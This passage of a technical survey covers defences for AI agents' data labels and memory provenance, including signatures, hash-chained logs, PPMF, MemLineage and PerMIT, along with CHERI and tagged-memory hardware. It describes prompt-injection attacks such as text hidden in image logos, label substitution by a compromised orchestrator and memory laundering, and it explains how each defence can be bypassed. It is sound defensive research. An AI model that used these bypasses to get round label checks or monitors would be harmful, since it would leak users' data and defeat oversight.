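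Coarse labels also make privileges coarse. Krohn and colleagues note that Jif, a version of Java with built-in labels, can give a single function the right to declassify data, while Flume has to give that right to a whole process. Any bug in that process could then release the data, so the process should contain as little code as possible.

Porter, Bond and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *Practical Fine-Grained Decentralized Information Flow Control Using Laminar*. Labels in the operating system are inefficient or imprecise for data structures inside a program, while labels in a programming language don't protect files and network connections. Their system, Laminar, uses one set of labels for both.

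## Signed labels and provenance in stored agent memory

A separate container protects a label only while the label is inside it. Agents also save data for later, often in a file or database that other programs can write to, and pass data to agents on other machines. By the time a policy check reads a saved label, it may be unclear which programs have had access to it. Cryptography can let the check detect that a program changed the label, but it can't prevent the change.

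### What hashes, codes, signatures and logs prove

Suppose Alex's agent saves Priya's sales email in its memory, labeled with the permitted readers {Alex, Priya}. A plugin with access to the memory file could add Marco to the label, and the agent might send him the sales figures a week later.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make it impractical to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If the agent hashes the email together with its label and later gets the same fingerprint, neither has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so if the agent keeps the fingerprint in the same file as the label, the plugin can add Marco and then replace the fingerprint. The fingerprint is useful only if the agent keeps it where the plugin can't write.

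A message authentication code is a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key. Programs usually compute one with HMAC, which combines the key with a hash function. A correct code shows that someone with the key computed it for exactly this email and this label. The program that checks the code needs the same key, so it could also have forged the label.

A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking. Any program can check a signed label with the public key but can't use that key to sign a new one, which suits agents that belong to different companies. A signature also identifies the key that made it, whereas a message authentication code doesn't show which of the programs sharing a key produced it.

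Each of these methods protects only the data it covers. To prevent label swapping, the signature has to cover the text and the label together.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a label is current. Suppose Marco could once read the email, and Priya later removed his access. A plugin that kept the old record can put it back, and its signature is still valid. Deleting a record leaves no invalid signature behind either. A hash-chained log deals with both cases by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

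hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, changing or removing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who knows the correct newest hash can detect the change. Someone who can rewrite both the log and the only copy of that hash can rebuild the chain, so another machine should also store that hash. A Merkle log arranges the hashes in a tree instead, which lets a program prove that the log contains an entry by supplying a few hashes rather than the whole log.

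None of these methods shows that a label was right in the first place.

### The key's location

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents Rel(AI)Build, a tool that manages the configuration files that steer coding agents. When it installs a file, it compares the file's hash with the one in a central registry and stops if they differ. It then records the installed files in a lockfile, to which it adds an HMAC.

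By default, the tool derives its key from the lockfile's location on the machine. Any process running under the same user account can read the key and stamp a forged lockfile. Madatha therefore says that the stamp detects accidental corruption, such as a faulty merge, but not forgery by such a process. An organisation's own signing key would give stronger protection, but the tool doesn't yet support one.

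A plugin usually runs under the same user account as the agent, and often in the same process. If the agent signs its labels with a key in its own memory, a plugin that can change a label can also read the key and re-sign the label. The signature then adds little protection against hostile code, but it still reveals accidental changes and changes by programs without access to the key.

Each line of Rel(AI)Build's audit log contains a hash of its own content, and the published checking procedure tests each line separately. The procedure would therefore not detect a missing line, or a line that someone had changed and hashed again, even though Madatha calls the log hash-chained. In a test of its install check, the tool detected all ten modified files, but Madatha points out that this only confirms that a hash check detects a changed hash.

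Moving the key to a separate process prevents a plugin from copying it, but the plugin may still be able to use it. If the process signs any label that the agent submits, the plugin can submit Priya's email with the readers {Alex, Priya, Marco} and receive a valid signature. The signing process therefore has to work out the label itself, for example from the mail server's list of recipients, or refuse any label that is less restrictive than the labels of the inputs. It then does the same job as the guards in GitHub's gateway and belongs to the trusted computing base for the same reason.

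### A genuine label on the wrong call

Even if nobody can forge a label, an agent may be able to choose which genuine label to present. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues tested this case while studying instructions hidden in images. An attacker hides text in an email signature's logo, where text filters can't detect it. When one of the agent's tools extracts the text, it enters the conversation as ordinary tool output.

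The defence is a software layer that all MCP tool calls pass through. When a tool returns data, the layer creates a record containing the data, the tool's name, a trust label and the identifiers of the inputs, and computes an HMAC over all of it. The layer labels the output untrusted if the tool decodes concealed or encoded content, or if any of its inputs was untrusted. The agent receives only a handle to the record.

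The layer also keeps a ledger of these records and, for each agent, a list of the untrusted items that have entered its context. Agents can't edit the ledger or the lists. Before a critical call, such as sending an email or exporting secrets, the layer traces the call's arguments back through the ledger and checks the agent's list. It blocks the call if it finds an untrusted item in either place.

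In the substitution test, the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The orchestrator had read a harmless configuration file and held a genuine label marking that file as trusted. When the text decoded from the image led it to request an export of secrets, it attached the configuration file's label to the request and left out the image.

A check that relied on the supplied label found a valid code and allowed the export. The layer's own check blocked the export because the context's list still contained the decoded text. In a context with no decoded text, the layer allowed a legitimate critical call.

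Yocam and colleagues also had a compromised agent forge a trusted label and send it to a remote checker that had no access to the ledger. They ran both attacks with parts of the defence switched off:

| Version of the defence | Genuine label from unrelated data | Forged label sent to a remote checker |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without the HMAC | Blocked | Leaked |
| Without the layer's own lineage | Leaked | Blocked |

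The HMAC proves that a label is genuine, but only the lineage connects the call to the data that influenced it.

Each cell is the result of a fixed check, so the table shows how the parts work rather than how often attacks would succeed in practice. In the main test, all 24 hidden instructions caused a leak without a defence, and a scanner for suspicious keywords missed 15. The layer blocked all 24. A simple taint tracker in the agent's own process also blocked them all, because no agent tampered with the labels in that test.

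The context rule also blocks legitimate work. In one test task, the layer refused to pay an invoice whose number came from a scanned image. An authorised person or policy can endorse that particular number, and the layer logs the decision. With endorsement, all three test tasks were completed, up from two.

The protection depends on the developer's list of decoding tools. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded. Plain text from an ordinary mail-reading tool also counts as trusted, so the layer needs a longer list or a second defence. It also can't track decoded text once an agent paraphrases it and passes it on through a channel outside the layer.

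The key is less isolated than it first appears, because the code that creates the records runs inside the tool handlers, in the server process that holds the key. Yocam and colleagues assume that attackers can't run code in that process, but a hostile plugin installed as a tool on the server would break that assumption.

### Laundering through memory

Xu and colleagues measured how often an agent's summary hides the outside source of its content, a problem called memory provenance laundering. They had several models write memories for attacks based on AgentDojo. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or gave it similar authority, but only 8% of the attacks led to the harmful action. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 100% and 49%. Stored memories can therefore be unsafe even when few attacks succeed.

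Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) keeps the label outside the text that the model writes. The model supplies the summary, and the platform records its source, trust level, history of changes and whether it came from outside. There are six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If several sources support a claim in a memory, the claim has no more authority than the least trusted of them:

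authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source)

Before a tool call, ordinary code looks for the memories that support it. The code uses explicit memory identifiers if the call has them, and otherwise matches details such as an account, file or web address. If the match is ambiguous, it keeps every candidate and applies the lowest trust level. The required level then depends on the action:

- Reading or searching requires at least external.
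- Opening a saved workflow requires user history.
- Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password requires user-confirmed.

If a stranger's web page recommends a payment workflow, the agent's memory of it stays labelled external, even if the agent's summary describes the workflow as the user's habit. The agent can mention the workflow, but the memory can't authorise a payment. Only a recorded confirmation for the same user, target and kind of action can raise the memory's authority.

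In one set of 30 attacks with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 succeeded without a defence. A filter that looked for suspicious content let six attacks through and blocked half the legitimate actions. PPMF stopped every attack and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The same authorisation rule without the provenance records also stopped every attack, but it blocked every legitimate action.

These results partly follow from how the researchers built the tests. In the largest, with 3,680 web pages, they paired every malicious page with an unconfirmed action and every harmless page with a confirmed one, so a check that reads accurate confirmation records could hardly fail. The tests show that PPMF applies its rule correctly, but they are weaker evidence about whether a real platform would record the right facts.

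Xu and colleagues therefore also damaged the records, using 629 attacks and 97 legitimate actions from AgentDojo runs:

| Change to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of provenance missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of provenance missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
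| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions relabelled as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

The safe defaults for missing records stop attacks but also block legitimate actions. Relabelling a source as user history did not help the attacker here, since the harmful actions all required a confirmation. Lowering an action's risk label helped the attacker slightly more than forging a confirmation, so a developer who protects only the labels on data leaves the agent exposed to tampering with the labels on actions.

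Xu and colleagues place corrupted labels outside their threat model because PPMF has no other evidence to check them against. Their attacker can write web pages and messages, but can't write trusted records or change the platform. The proof relies on these limits because the check can't distinguish a forged confirmation from a real one. For production systems, they recommend append-only logs, signed records of user confirmations and signed descriptions of tool inputs and outputs. They say these measures would make the trusted part of the system easier to inspect, but would not protect PPMF from a compromised platform.

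### Signed entries and their ancestors in MemLineage

Labels in the FIDES planner last for one run, and NeuroTaint's saved marks have no signatures. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes signing every memory entry together with its trust label and a list of the entries that influenced it. The user, agent or tool that writes an entry signs it with its own private key. Before signing, the system puts each record into a single fixed encoding so that two different records can't produce the same bytes.

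MemLineage also adds every entry to a Merkle log. When the agent retrieves a memory, the system checks the signature and the log, and discards the entry if either check fails. To delete an entry, it adds a deletion record and leaves the old entry in the log. In the paper's tests, writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took less than 0.1, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

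The researchers compared MemLineage with a version that had signatures and a log but no lineage. They used three attacks:

| Attack | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a registered key adds an entry | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned entry arrives by an accepted route and gets the agent's signature | Succeeded | Blocked |
| The agent summarises a stranger's text and signs the summary | Succeeded | Blocked |

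In the last attack, the signature is genuine because the agent did write the summary. It doesn't show where the agent got the content.

MemLineage assigns each entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Every parent entry p of a new entry c has a weight w between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it influenced c. The new entry takes the highest, and so least trusted, level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

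trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent retrieved before writing, which is as conservative as the join in FIDES. A second language model can instead estimate each parent's influence. This restricts fewer entries but can lose a label over several summaries.

Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives the first summary in a chain a weight of 0.9 and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further step. The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the external label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. Raising the threshold makes the label disappear sooner.

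MemLineage treats a memory entry as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. In its boundary tests, the attacks therefore succeeded when the agent left out an untrusted parent or when that parent's weight fell to 0.2. A strict mode closes the first gap by blocking sensitive actions based on a memory without parents. But it also blocks actions based on a reminder that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms the action again.

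The system presents trust labels to its policy check as markers in the prompt text. Ouyang and Hou say the model can't produce these markers unescaped. Once a signed label becomes a marker in the prompt, its protection therefore depends on that escaping, and LangChain's flaws show how easily escaping can go wrong.

The three attacks in the table ran in a fixed simulation without a live model. Another test gave GPT-5.3-Codex a two-session task in which the agent summarised an outside document and later retrieved only the summary. The agent sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

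Another test used six banking tasks and an agent modified to be unusually willing to follow instructions in tool output. The attacker succeeded in all six tasks with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage. With a repair feature that replaced the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill, the agent completed four of the six tasks. The trusted details came from the benchmark's answers, so a real system would need another reliable source, such as the bank's invoice records.

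MemLineage assumes that attackers can't read the private keys or change anything in the agent's process apart from the memory entries. The process holds keys for the user and the agent, so a hostile plugin inside it could sign a forged entry as either of them. The signatures can still protect entries from someone who can write to the database but has no access to the process.

### Display and confirmation in PerMIT

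MemLineage has to estimate which memories influenced an agent. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping untrusted memories out of the main model's context. Only what the user typed and values that someone has confirmed count as trusted. If the main model requests any other memory, it receives a handle instead of the text. A separate model without tools can search and summarise the untrusted memories, but its summaries stay untrusted.

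PerMIT stores memories in immutable blocks. A summary becomes a new block and can't replace the label on an old one. For a single user, an untrusted value can become trusted only if a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user or a verifying model then accepts the value.

Jiang and colleagues proved two properties and checked the proofs for the single-user system in the Lean 4 proof assistant. The first property, Action Integrity, is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user endorsed, byte for byte, for that tool.

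Reasoning Integrity concerns the agent's behaviour. Consider two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, user input and random choices, but different untrusted memories. Let DT be everything that the gate displays and every decision made there, and let Beh be the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

An attacker can therefore change what the agent does only by changing something on display or a decision at the gate.

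Both proofs assume that the system labels data correctly by source, that stored blocks are immutable and that the gate displays values faithfully. Code that could overwrite a block, or show Alex one address and pass on another, would break the guarantee. Signatures could reveal a changed block if the attacker didn't have the key, but they wouldn't protect against a false display.

An endorsement covers one value for one tool, and the agent can reuse it later. Suppose Alex confirms Marco's address for an email about a meeting, and confirms the sales figures as the text of an email to Priya. Both values are now endorsed for the mail tool, so the agent could send the figures to Marco without violating Action Integrity.

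*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) instead binds each approval to the complete set of arguments, the session, an expiry time and a limited number of uses, so a new recipient requires a new approval. It accepts approvals only as events from the program that runs the agent, so a sentence in a document or a remembered conversation can't create one. The drawback is that users have to approve more requests.

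Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants a memory in one session and activates it in a later one. They observed no successful attacks, whether the agent's own model or smaller models checked the values at the gate. The proofs don't cover the quality of these decisions. If a verifying model accepts the attacker's address, PerMIT treats that address as endorsed.

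When people share memories, PerMIT also lets them use an item without confirming it themselves once enough different users have endorsed it for a tool. A rejection pauses this process and sends the item to a panel of users who later request it. Jiang and colleagues proved that the risk of accepting a poisoned item falls as the community grows, under assumptions that include a limit on how many identities the attacker controls.

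The researchers also had up to 90 agents build shared collections of knowledge without human involvement. None of the instructions that the researchers directly injected gained community approval, and new agents with access to the collections did significantly better on unfamiliar customer service tasks in telecommunications. However, trust in PerMIT describes an item's origin and authorisation, not its truth, so a false claim can become trusted if enough users endorse it.

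## Capability hardware and tagged memory

An ordinary processor sets memory limits for a whole process, so it can't stop a plugin from reaching the labels or signing keys of the program that loaded it. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) can limit the memory that each piece of code reaches. Other processor designs store a label with the data and check it on every access or carry it along as the program computes.

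### Pointers with built-in limits

A program finds its data through pointers. On a conventional 64-bit processor, a pointer is only a number that gives an address in memory. CHERI replaces this number with a 128-bit capability. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, describe its contents:

- The address takes up 64 bits, as before.
- The bounds are the lowest and highest addresses that code may reach with this capability.
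- The permissions determine whether code may use it to read data, write data or run instructions.
- The object type shows whether the capability is sealed.

The last three share the remaining 64 bits in compressed form.

One more bit, the validity tag, records whether the 128 bits are a genuine capability. The tag has no address of its own, so a program can't write to it as it would to data. The processor keeps tags next to the values in its registers and caches. In main memory, it keeps them in a reserved table that takes up less than 1% of that memory.

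Whenever code reads data, writes data or fetches an instruction, the processor checks the capability's tag, seal, permissions and bounds. If a check fails, the processor blocks the access and raises an exception. For memory accesses, this meets Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

Two rules prevent code from giving itself more access. Provenance validity means code can create a valid capability only from another valid one, using instructions designed for this. Monotonicity means the new capability can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities for all of memory. It passes capabilities to the boot loader, which passes them to the operating system, which passes them to the applications. Each stage can narrow them first.

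Suppose a function has a capability for reading and writing 1,000 bytes. It can derive a capability that only permits reading the first 100 bytes, and give that to a plugin. The plugin can narrow this capability further but can't recover write permission or access to the other 900 bytes.

### Overwriting a stored capability

Suppose a program has stored a capability in memory, and a bug then writes one byte of ordinary data over part of it. The following happens:

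1. The processor carries out the write and clears the tag. It doesn't raise an exception yet, because programs often reuse memory that used to contain pointers.
2. The program later loads the damaged capability. It can still read the address and the other fields as numbers.
3. If the program tries to use the value as a pointer, the processor finds that the tag is clear and raises an exception.

Restoring the original byte would not restore the tag, because ordinary writes can't create a valid capability. Park, Pai and Melham (2022), in *A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification*, show this with a short C program that copies a pointer to an address one byte out of alignment, then to an aligned address. The final copy has the same bits as the original, and the program runs normally on conventional hardware. On a CHERI processor, the program fails when it uses the copy, because CHERI stores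 tags only for capabilities at aligned addresses.

Two threads can't combine their writes to get around this rule either. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use*, the processor writes a capability and its tag in a single step. If one thread stores a valid capability while another writes arbitrary data to the same memory location, no code can see the arbitrary data with a valid tag.

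Tags exist only in the machine's registers and memory. When the operating system CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI, moves part of a program's memory to disk, it has to record which values had tags and derive those capabilities again when it loads the memory back. Tags would not protect an agent's saved memories or its messages to another machine, so CHERI does not replace signatures.

### A genuine pointer to untrustworthy data

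The validity tag shows that a pointer is genuine, not that the data it points to is trustworthy. If an agent loads an email from a stranger, the program gets a valid capability for the text, including any instructions hidden in it. The processor doesn't track where the text came from or who may read it.

A label is usually ordinary data. If a plugin has a capability to write to the memory that holds the list of people allowed to read Priya's email, it can add Marco, and the change will pass every hardware check. To prevent this, the program must not give the plugin that capability.

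CHERI is more helpful against accidents. In C and C++ programs compiled for it, the compiler and the memory allocator set the bounds of each variable or block of memory, usually without changes to the source code. A bug that writes past the end of a text buffer then causes an exception instead of overwriting a label stored next to the buffer.

CHERI gives little protection between pieces of Python code in the same interpreter, because the interpreter uses its own valid capabilities to carry out whatever the code requests. A plugin could therefore assign a new label to an entry in `additional_properties` on a CHERI machine, just as it could on any other. To protect the label from the plugin, a developer needs a boundary that the interpreter can't cross on the plugin's behalf.

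### Sealing and compartments

Code can store a sealed capability and pass it on, but can't modify it or use it to access memory until it is unsealed. To seal or unseal a capability, code needs a separate capability with permission to do so for its object type (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, *PICASSO*, 2026). Sealing is a hardware counterpart to Morris's software sealers.

CHERI uses sealing to build compartments within a process. Code can reach a piece of memory only if a chain of capabilities leads there from the processor's registers. A plugin with no such chain to a region can't read or write it, even if it knows the address. Compartments can still share data when the program deliberately gives both a capability for it.

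A plugin also needs a way to call code in another compartment, which must then run with access that the plugin doesn't have. Monotonicity would normally rule this out, so CHERI provides a controlled exception:

1. The plugin receives two sealed capabilities with the same object type. One points to the other compartment's code and the other to its data.
2. The plugin can't use either capability directly, but it can pass both to a special jump instruction.
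3. The processor checks that the object types match, unseals both capabilities and jumps to the code at its predetermined entry point.

The called code can now use its own data, but the plugin cannot choose where that code starts. The called code must still reject improper requests, as a separate signing process must.

The CHERI researchers have machine-checked proofs for the MIPS version that arbitrary code can't increase its own access before control passes to another compartment. They have also proved that code can't change memory it had no permission to reach. These proofs cover the instruction set's definition. The researchers test their processor designs against simulators generated from that definition, which gives less certainty than a proof. Software also has to assign the capabilities correctly, since the processor can't check whether a plugin should have received one.

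*μFork* (Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier, 2025) shows that compartments can be fast. It used CHERI to isolate programs within a single address space, whereas conventional systems normally give each program its own. The system ran the Redis database and the Nginx web server unmodified. It could copy a running program in 54 microseconds, 3.7 times faster than a version of FreeBSD on the same kind of hardware.

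### Freed memory

CHERI's basic checks don't detect when a capability is out of date. After a program frees memory, the allocator may use it for something else. Any code that kept the old capability could then read or change the new contents, including any label stored there. Watson and colleagues therefore consider protection against such reuse important for compartments.

Revoking old capabilities is difficult because code can copy them freely and no central table lists the copies. CheriBSD uses Cornucopia Reloaded, which puts freed memory in quarantine. It periodically searches the program's memory for capabilities that point to quarantined areas and clears their tags, so the allocator can safely reuse those areas. Until the search, a program can still access freed memory by mistake, and the quarantine increases memory use.

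PICASSO gives each block of memory an identifier, which every capability for that block carries. A table records which identifiers are valid. When the program frees the block, PICASSO changes one entry in the table, which disables all the old capabilities at once. This added about 5% to running time on SPEC, a standard set of processor benchmarks, and 3–8% on average for two databases and a communication library. PICASSO has about two million identifiers and must search memory when they run out. One SPEC program that allocates a lot of memory took 38% longer and used about 80% more memory.

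*PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a "poison" capability into the freed memory, which blocks access to it immediately. This also works for nested allocators, which get a large block of memory from the system and divide it up themselves. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, has an allocator of this kind, so a scheme that protects only the system's allocator would miss some of CPython's stale pointers. PoisonCap ran no slower than a version of Cornucopia that erases memory before reuse.

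These methods protect the heap, where programs store data that may outlive a single function call. A function's local variables are on the stack, and their memory becomes free when the function returns. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends PICASSO's identifiers to the stack, so that capabilities for local variables stop working when the function returns. To save identifiers, its compiler assigns new ones only to functions whose local pointers might still be in use after the function returns. The combined protection for heap and stack added about 4% overhead on SPEC and 10–14% on two databases.

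FRESCO argues that complete protection has become more urgent because AI agents can help automate exploit development. Researchers tested all three schemes on CHERI-Toooba, an experimental processor design that runs on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip.

### Faults in the hardware

CHERI is designed to protect against malicious or faulty software, not against physical interference with the chip. An attacker who can cause faults may be able to flip a stored bit or make the processor skip a check. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a degree thesis hosted by Ericsson, Schreyer (2026) tested the effect of such faults in an emulator.

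One or two precisely targeted faults were enough to defeat the protection in each of four scenarios:

- a write past the end of a buffer
- a change to the order in which the program runs its instructions
- a change to data that affects a security decision
- access to freed memory

The third scenario is the most relevant to labels, because a policy check relies on them as data.

Schreyer describes the number of faults as a lower bound. The emulator can change exactly the right bit at the right moment, which may be much harder on a real chip. None of the attacks worked without a fault, so CHERI still made them more difficult. Schreyer recommends error-correcting memory for capabilities, authentication codes for their fields, and repeating the most important checks.

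Physical attacks are a greater concern for cars and other devices that an attacker can handle than for an agent in a guarded data centre. But some faults don't require physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, software flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby locations.

### Tags that mark untrusted data

Unlike CHERI's validity tag, the hardware tags in some other designs serve as information-flow labels. *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Suh, Lee and colleagues, 2004) proposed a processor with a one-bit taint mark for each byte of memory. The operating system marks data from untrusted sources, such as the network, as "spurious". When the program copies that data or uses it in a calculation, the processor usually marks the result as spurious too.

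The processor raises an exception if the program tries to run spurious data as instructions or use it as the address for a jump or write. In one of the paper's examples, a program reads a line of text into a buffer that is too small. The text overwrites the return address, which determines where the program continues after the current function. Because the new address came from the input, it is marked as spurious, and the processor stops the program before it jumps there.

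In simulations, the design stopped all 20 buffer overflow attacks in a standard test set. The best earlier tool tested on that set had detected half. The design also stopped three attacks of another kind, and it raised no false alarms while Debian Linux started and ordinary programs ran.

In Suh and colleagues' evaluation, programs ran 1.1% slower on average and 23% slower in the worst case. The worst case is high partly because they gave the comparison processor extra cache to match the space used for tags. With equal data caches, the slowdown was below 0.1% even in the worst case. Memory use rose by 1.44% on average. A separate tag for every byte would have added 12.5%, but more than 85% of memory pages needed only one tag for the whole page.

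The design can lose taint marks in two ways that resemble the failures in Perl and Ruby. It does not track implicit flows, and it leaves the result unmarked when a program adds a spurious number to a trusted pointer. Programs legitimately do this to look up table entries, and the design relies on them to check first that the number is within range.

Suh and colleagues assume that programs may contain bugs but are not malicious. They add instructions that let both applications and the operating system set and copy taint marks. A hostile plugin could mark an attacker's text as trusted, because the hardware propagates the labels but doesn't control who may change them.

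Kannan, Dalton and Kozyrakis, who designed a related system, Raksha, considered higher-level attacks such as SQL injection the main threat by then. In SQL injection, untrusted text changes the meaning of a database command without corrupting any pointer. Prompt injection likewise requires no memory corruption, so the rules that stopped the buffer overflows would not detect it.

### Loki: HiStar's labels in memory

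Loki, a 2008 design, controls who may change labels. In *Hardware Enforcement of Application Security Policies Using Tagged Memory*, Zeldovich, Kannan and colleagues used Loki to enforce part of HiStar's label rules in the processor, so some protection remains even if an attacker takes over the operating system's kernel.

Each 32-bit word of memory has a 32-bit tag that stands for a HiStar label. A small program called the security monitor runs beneath the kernel, and only the monitor can change tags. It handles access as follows:

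1. The kernel creates an object, such as a block of memory for a file, and tells the monitor its label.
2. The monitor gives the object's memory the matching tag.
3. When a program tries to access the memory, the processor looks up the tag in a list of the program's current permissions.
4. If the tag isn't in the list, the processor calls the monitor, which compares the HiStar labels and either adds the permission or refuses access.

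The monitor also gives the labels themselves a tag that lets the kernel read them but not write to them. It similarly protects the table that maps each object's identifier to the object, so an attacker can't substitute another object under the same identifier.

A compromised kernel could still change a new label on its way from the application to the monitor. To limit the damage, the design gives each running thread its own instance of the kernel, with only that thread's access rights. An attacker who controls one instance can't change labels that the monitor has already received.

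Loki doesn't enforce all of HiStar's rules in hardware. HiStar's kernel still has to stop two cooperating programs from communicating through side effects, for example by freeing either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered pages of memory to signal one bit. If an attacker took over the kernel, a malicious web application could therefore leak the data of people who used it, but not other people's data.

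Loki cut HiStar's trusted code by more than half. Zeldovich and colleagues built an FPGA prototype and reported low performance overhead. Most device drivers remained in the trusted monitor, however, and a malicious kernel could still stop the machine from working.

### PUMP: rules defined in software

In Suh's design, the tag has only two values, and the hardware limits the choice of propagation rules. *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing* (Dhawan, Hritcu and colleagues, 2015) describes a more flexible design called PUMP, which attaches a tag to every word in memory and in the processor's registers. The tag can point to a larger data structure, so a label can contain as much information as a policy needs.

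Before each instruction takes effect, PUMP uses the tags of the inputs to decide whether to allow it. If PUMP allows the instruction, it also computes the result's tag. Software supplies the rules, so the same processor can enforce different policies. An error in those rules could still assign the wrong tag, as a faulty join would in FIDES.

An earlier paper on the design, *PUMP* (Dhawan, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2014), reported that a single policy typically added 10–40% to the running time of 28 benchmark programs. Suh and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown, but they tracked a single bit with simple rules.

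| Design | Meaning of the tag | What can change it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | The value is a valid capability | Capability instructions can preserve it, and ordinary writes clear it | Less than 1% of memory for tags, and pointers twice as long |
| Suh and colleagues | The data may come from an untrusted source | The processor, the operating system and the application | 1.1% more running time on average, 1.44% more memory |
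| Loki | A number that stands for the data's label | The security monitor | Low, according to its designers |
| PUMP | Whatever the policy defines | The policy's rules | Typically 10–40% more running time for one policy |

The three designs that use tags as labels track data within one computer. If an agent sends text to a language model on another machine, the tags don't travel with the text. The agent's software then has to label the response, as it does in FIDES.

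### Hardware that developers can use

CHERI is the easiest of these designs to try. In October 2025, Kressel and colleagues listed three hardware implementations: Arm's Morello development board, SCI's CHERIoT devices and Codasip's X730 processor core. CHERIoT is a version for small embedded systems, and lowRISC's Sonata board also uses it. The CheriBSD guide lists several open-source processor designs for FPGAs and recommends an emulator for people without a Morello board or a suitable FPGA.

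Morello comes closest to an ordinary server or desktop processor, but *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes it as experimental and says that Arm made only a limited number. *About CHERI* (Moore, 2025), a set of slides from April 2025, still put a question mark after a commercial Arm version. The CHERI researchers publish their own specification of the instruction set, *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), which reached version 9 in September 2023.

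The projects in this section tested operating systems, databases, web servers and other conventional software, and none used the hardware to protect an agent's labels. Faily's study gives some idea of how much work it takes to move existing software to CHERI. Over 12 months, 15 teams from companies and universities ported defence-related programs to Morello. Some found the porting trivial, but many had to reduce the scope of their projects.

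One team ported a Python interpreter that runs without an operating system. Another had trouble installing a Python package because the package depended on NumPy and SciPy, two widely used libraries that nobody had yet ported to CheriBSD. An agent with many Python dependencies could have the same problem. Teams also struggled to find adequate guidance on compartments, the part of CHERI that could separate a plugin from the labels in its process. Faily warns that a poorly configured CHERI system could introduce weaknesses, partly because some development tools have unsafe default settings.
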